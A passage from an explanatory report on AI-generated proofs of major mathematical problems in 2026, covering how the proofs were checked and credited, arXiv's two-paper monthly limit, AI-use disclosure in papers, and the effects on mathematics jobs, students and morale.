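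Douglas and colleagues on the committee defended a short, fixed delay, arguing that checking had exposed the weak theorem and the missing credit. But they also thought that a group should not set the policy it applies. They want physicists to decide the policy openly, preferably through a professional society, and will not hold anything back until then.

Alpöge did the opposite and published all the code at once, so outsiders could check it within a day. This worked well because the theorem had a short statement that everyone already accepted. Experts on Yang–Mills first had to decide what the right theorem was, so the same approach would have worked less well there.

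The Yang–Mills proof fails to credit earlier work, a fault that mathematicians had complained about in August and found again in the October release. AGMAI had explicitly asked companies to search the literature, and by 26 October OpenAI had had almost four weeks to act on that request. The company now describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". This is honest about their condition, but it also lowers expectations, because nobody expects raw data to cite earlier work. OpenAI announced this result as a discovery, however, and mathematicians expect a proof to include those citations.

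The Riemann proof can't really be judged on this yet. Until someone identifies the ideas in it, nobody can say whose they are.

The new proofs are harder to read than the old ones. The Yang–Mills manuscript is about seven times as long as the Navier–Stokes one, which Lei and Ren spent two months on. Two days after the Lean version came out, Antipov (2026) reported in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* that nobody could fully understand the proof. Reading Alpöge's 250,000 pages at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

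Longer proofs may partly reflect harder problems, but length was not the only complaint. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a post on the computer scientist Henry Yuen's website, describes an earlier OpenAI proof that covers routine preparation at length and introduces the crucial step only in its fourth section, as if it were obvious.

Alpöge at least admitted that the long version was unreadable and did not present it as a paper, but someone still has to explain it.

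Mathematicians have begun to set a useful standard for disclosing AI use in their own papers. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) is a November paper about a two-dimensional relative of the Yang–Mills problem. Its disclosure statement dates the main ideas to before February 2026 and lists the talks where the team presented them. It also lists by number the seven lemmas and propositions that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol helped to prove, so readers can see almost exactly where AI contributed.

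Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof is useful in a similar way, since it separates guiding the search from Claude's suggestion, but it is much less exact. Outsiders can repeat the check but not the search, because Alpöge used Anthropic's internal models. On 15 November, OpenAI promised in *Our new blog for science* to give practical guidance on checking AI's work and on where a method falls short. That should help scientists who use its products, but the promise doesn't cover publishing the prompts and failures behind OpenAI's own proofs.

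### How people reacted

On the morning the Riemann proof was announced, the mathematician Yates called it "Huge news, if true" and warned that experts still had to check that the formal theorem matched the actual hypothesis. By the next day, the Lean community had endorsed the proof. Romero, who writes about AI, concluded that mathematicians were watching "a field die".

The proof overshadowed a result that would have been the biggest news in mathematics in an ordinary year. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force, which settles the question that OpenAI's September proof had left open.

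The physicists on the Yang–Mills committee called the developments "remarkable" and are planning meetings to help others understand them. They have also offered to look at other people's work on the four-dimensional theory. The committee has received several submissions and is recruiting more experts, but it cannot promise to review every submission.

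## Papers, students and jobs in mathematics by December 2026

People who call AI a threat to the profession may mean that there will be fewer jobs, that students will learn less, that mathematicians will lose credit for their ideas, or that the work will no longer seem worth doing. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a university could keep all its mathematics staff to teach calculus to engineers, even if none of them saw any point in research.

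The best figures so far are about papers. Mathematicians claim credit by publishing, and universities look at publications when they decide whom to hire.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a free website, before a journal referees them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not verify the proofs. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two papers a month.

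Boboris (2026) gives arXiv's reasons for the new rule in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. Now nobody knows what a reasonable rate is. The rule is a "stopgap" while arXiv works that out and improves its tools.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv, all subjects |
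|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 (first month of the limit) | 42,152 |

The number of submissions to arXiv doubled in the eight years to 2024 and almost doubled again in the next two. The submissions of September 2026 led to nearly 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small group of authors who send in many weak papers. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), he calls this unfair to everyone else, whose papers can be delayed for days or weeks.

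The October figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). It is 4.4 per cent higher than September's, although both months had 22 weekdays. Submissions had grown by an average of just under 3 per cent a month over the previous two years, so there is no sign yet that the limit has slowed growth. But this is only one month of data, and October's submissions might have been even higher without the limit.

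The rule is also easy to get round. As theHigherGeometer explains, it counts a person's submissions across all subjects, including rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. The academic blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Two mathematicians who always write together can post four papers a month, far more than nearly anyone in the field wrote before AI. The rule mainly restricts people who produce many papers alone. One person, for example, would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts on arXiv.

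Avasthi (2026), a scientist who disclosed using Claude to help draft the argument, objects that arXiv has set the pace of science by how much time its volunteer moderators have rather than by how much science people are doing. That describes the rule fairly, but mathematicians are short of time too. If they cannot keep up with the papers already on arXiv, more papers would not help them much.

### AI in mathematics papers

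Those totals cover every subject on arXiv, and mathematics is a modest part of them. *Article statistics for 2024* lists 3,605 new mathematics articles for September of that year, a little under a fifth of all submissions, and 43,442 for the whole year. Mathematics has probably grown more slowly than the total since then, because a lot of the growth is in papers about AI itself. Avasthi reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category have grown more than sixfold in two years. (Gault applies the sixfold increase to the whole of computer science, but that cannot be right. Computer science was already too large a share of arXiv in 2024 to grow that much while the total only doubled.)

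The evidence is better on how mathematicians write their papers. Abrishami (2026) found that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4 per cent in April. In August, 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, which would be about 180 papers even if mathematicians posted no more that month than in August 2024. Most of these presumably never made the news, so AI's part in everyday research is much larger than the list of famous solved problems suggests.

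Some of the rise from 4 to 25 per cent may come from mathematicians reporting AI use they had not disclosed before, since the Leiden Declaration asked them in June to disclose it. Others probably still don't, so the true share in August was likely above a quarter.

arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, and punishes them for not checking the output. CERN Courier (2026) gives two examples of what can lead to a year's suspension: references to papers that do not exist, and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the year is over, according to The Aperiodical, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept an author's paper before arXiv will.

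The rule is easy to apply because a moderator can look up a reference without understanding the paper. For the same reason, it does not catch the faults that worry mathematicians most. A paper with accurate references would pass even if its proof were wrong or used somebody's idea without mentioning them. People serving a suspension also need referees, who are already in short supply.

Journals across all fields had more submissions too. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) compares the first quarter of 2026 with the year before. Submissions rose by 81 per cent at journals that had received fewer than 15 papers a quarter, and by 20 per cent at those that had received more than 1,500. That is at most about a dozen extra papers for a small journal and 300 or more for a large one. Some of the extra papers may be legitimate research.

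### Credit

Hiring committees used to be able to assume that anyone who wrote a long, difficult paper could do sustained, difficult work. They can no longer be sure, even if the candidate has followed every rule. An honest statement that AI helped with a proof may not show whether the candidate had the main idea or could explain it without the model. The detailed disclosure in November's paper on two-dimensional Yang–Mills–Higgs theory is much more useful to a committee.

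There is already strong evidence that mathematicians have lost credit for earlier work. Specialists found missing citations in OpenAI's August results, in the October release and in the Yang–Mills proof. A company can, at least in principle, fix these by adding the references. Henry Wilton's wider complaint, published in Proofs and Prompts' collection of reactions, is harder to address. Wilton calls it a "basic financial injustice" that models learned to reason by copying arguments that mathematicians had made available for free. Adding references cannot settle this complaint, because it is about who gets the money, and most of the people whose arguments trained the models will never appear in a reference list.

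Some credit for proofs now goes to nobody. Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said of OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). OpenAI does not want the medal, but anyone who had hoped to earn one for this proof has lost the chance.

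### Jobs

No figures yet show that AI has reduced the number of jobs for mathematicians, but such an effect could hardly have appeared by December 2026. American universities usually advertise in the autumn for jobs that start the following autumn, so most mathematicians who started jobs there in 2026 got their offers before OpenAI announced the unit-distance disproof in May. Most students who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 had applied the previous winter, when AI was solving minor Erdős problems. This winter's applications and job advertisements will be the first that could reflect the events of September to November.

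When the numbers do arrive, they will be hard to interpret, because hiring in mathematics can fall sharply without any help from AI. In April 2010, after the financial crisis, the American Mathematical Society (2010) estimated that US departments were trying to fill 775 positions. It compared this with the 1,543 academic positions that had been open to new doctorates in 2006–07. The market did not return to a boom afterwards. Jahan, Barr and colleagues, in *Academic Recruitment, Hiring, and Attrition during 2018–2019*, give between 791 and 849 tenure-track positions in mathematics a year from 2014 to 2019. (A tenure-track position can become permanent. The counts do not cover exactly the same kinds of job, so they give only a rough picture.)

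American universities were also under financial pressure before this year's results. The American Economic Association (2025) lists what happened to them in 2025:

- the government reduced research grants and suspended some existing ones
- it paid less towards the overhead costs of research
- rich universities faced a higher tax on their endowments
- foreign students had more trouble getting visas

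The association was studying the market for economists, but mathematics departments belong to the same universities. If those departments hire fewer people in 2027, some people will blame AI, though the cuts may be the real reason. A fairer test of AI's effect would compare mathematics with other subjects at the same universities, and with mathematics in countries that made no such cuts.

Jobs may not disappear quickly, because universities need mathematicians to teach. AI's solutions to some famous problems do not reduce the number of engineers who have to learn calculus. That protection would be weaker if universities let AI take over much of the teaching, or if governments decided that research no longer needed as many people.

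Any decline in jobs would affect young mathematicians first. If a country has 1,000 permanent positions and people hold them for 30 years, about 33 become free each year. If universities leave ten of those empty to save money, the profession shrinks by only 1 per cent, but new PhDs have 30 per cent fewer jobs to apply for.

Students were already in a difficult position. *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (2026) describes how they drop out at each stage. Many leave in the first year of a doctorate, and only some of those who finish pursue an academic career. Those who do often spend years in temporary research jobs, and only some of them get a permanent position. A student who decides this winter that mathematics is too risky may therefore be reacting to AI, to the cuts, or to odds that were already poor.

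### Students whose problems disappear

The Straits Times reports that experts expect graduate students to be affected most. A professor with a permanent job can move to another problem, but a student has a few years of funding and needs a new result before it runs out. Terence Tao said in October that OpenAI's release had disrupted the work of junior researchers, according to EconoTimes.

No first-hand account has surfaced from a doctoral student whose thesis problem was solved in the October release. The closest documented case involves two MIT students who, with Dor Minzer, rushed out their theorem on 4-to-1 games and so kept the credit. They could do this only because they had already finished the mathematics and Minzer had heard the rumours in time. Students whose proofs were incomplete, or whose supervisors had not heard the rumours, could not have done the same.

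Work on a problem can still be useful after someone else solves it first. The mathematicians who had been studying colourings of three-dimensional space since August used OpenAI's proof to get a new result. Knowing the subject well helped them see how the proof could be used. A student could do the same, although it takes confidence to start again on a problem that has mattered to them for years.

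The Fields medallists had argued in September that students learn by working on unsolved problems. In Proofs and Prompts' collection, Henry Bradford worries instead that bright young people may not want to become students at all. Becoming good enough to contribute takes a great deal of time and effort, and he fears they will no longer have a reason to put it in. A better supply of practice problems would not address that concern.

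Bradford thinks mathematicians need to agree on what a realistic path into the subject now looks like. Supervisors cannot just look for problems that are too hard for AI, because people and AI systems solved 17 of the 68 problems on the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark within about two months, and a doctorate takes much longer. A list of the thousands of October problems on which OpenAI's model failed would help a little, but it would soon be out of date. So far OpenAI has apparently published only the total.

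A more promising approach is to change what counts as a thesis. A student might write a clear account of a proof that nobody understands, or find a much simpler proof. Grant Sanderson's proposal to give credit for motivated explanations would help, as would the recommendation from October's Harvard meeting that universities recognise more kinds of scholarly work. The Association for Human Mathematics also has working groups on teaching and hiring. These are all proposals, and as far as public reports show, no department has announced new rules for its dissertations. A student who starts such a thesis today can't be sure that hiring committees will value it in five years.

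### Working for the companies

AI companies now offer an alternative to academic jobs, at least for some of the best mathematicians. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, reports that a Fields medallist left academia for OpenAI on the day they received the medal. Levent Alpöge works at Anthropic, and Mark Sellke took leave from a university to work for OpenAI.

These jobs do not make up for missing university positions. The companies have hired famous people with rare skills, and there is no public count of the mathematicians they employ. A mathematician who leaves a university for OpenAI may earn more and get early access to the best models, but usually stops supervising doctoral students. If many leading researchers did this, training could suffer even if mathematicians as a group earned more than ever.

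The companies also give mathematicians money and tools. For example, OpenAI gives Timothy Gowers free access to its most powerful public models. On 6 October OpenAI promised to pay for "a series of workshops, conferences, and special programs" on understanding major results by AI. The announcement did not include a budget or dates.

A company, almost certainly OpenAI, offered $5 million for reading AI papers. If a postdoctoral researcher costs a university $100,000 a year, $5 million would pay for 50 of them for one year, or ten for five years. That would be a generous gift to any single department, but it is very little for a profession that was filling around 800 tenure-track positions a year in the United States alone.

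Company money may also be less dependable than a grant. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped sponsoring the Caltech Mathathon within weeks of offering to. A weekend event could find other sponsors, but a department could not plan a five-year doctorate around money that might be withdrawn so quickly. OpenAI is also offering to fund work on results by AI, which could draw people away from questions that only interest mathematicians. AGMAI's suggestion that independent institutions hand out the money would reduce this risk if they could also spend some of it on other topics.

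### Whether the work still seems worth doing

Loss of purpose is the hardest of the four threats to measure. Most of the evidence is what mathematicians wrote about their feelings in the days after the October release. Bradford described "disorientation and bewilderment", and Nicholas Williams was sad for people who like solving problems. These reactions do not show how most mathematicians feel or whether these feelings will last.

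Wilton suggests that solved problems can feel like a loss because open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries. He writes that these problems give the subject structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and that mathematicians gave them their value. On this view, OpenAI used up something that belonged to other people. But mathematicians also use up a problem when they solve it, and they celebrate doing so. The speed is new, because the field normally has years to find the next goal.

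Language models have removed a main reason for Gowers's group to research how people find proofs, but he still considers the question interesting and valuable. Someone in his position can continue out of curiosity, though a younger colleague applying for a grant may find the research harder to justify.

### The case for optimism

Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he has "no doubt" that if the right mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 result families, they could do many new things with them, some of them practical. There is already some evidence that the ideas can lead to new mathematics, because within weeks other researchers were building on OpenAI's proofs about colouring the plane and multiplying matrices.

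More people can also take part. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, a college dropout, produced a new solution to an Erdős problem in January, and about 2,000 people applied to compete in or judge the Mathathon. A mathematician at a small university with no specialist nearby can now ask a model about an unfamiliar field. But the large number of weak papers has made it harder for newcomers to publish. Until January, a university email address was enough to start posting on arXiv. Now, according to Gault, new authors need an endorsement from someone who already posts there.

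The optimists also expect new kinds of work. Williams points out that mathematicians have never only solved problems from the literature. They also work to understand a subject and decide what the good conjectures should be. This part of the work may grow if models can settle a conjecture overnight, since somebody has to come up with the next one. According to Quanta Magazine, Sanderson went further in an October video, arguing that there has never been a better time to become a mathematician.

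Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the centre, but notes that this depends on people choosing it, and that they could instead leave the understanding and the applications to AI. If models also become better than people at choosing conjectures and explaining proofs, there may still be plenty of new mathematics, but that would no longer be a reason to employ more mathematicians. Even if people remain better at this work, somebody has to pay them. Universities already pay for research and teaching, but they have no established career for a person whose main job is to explain what a machine has proved.
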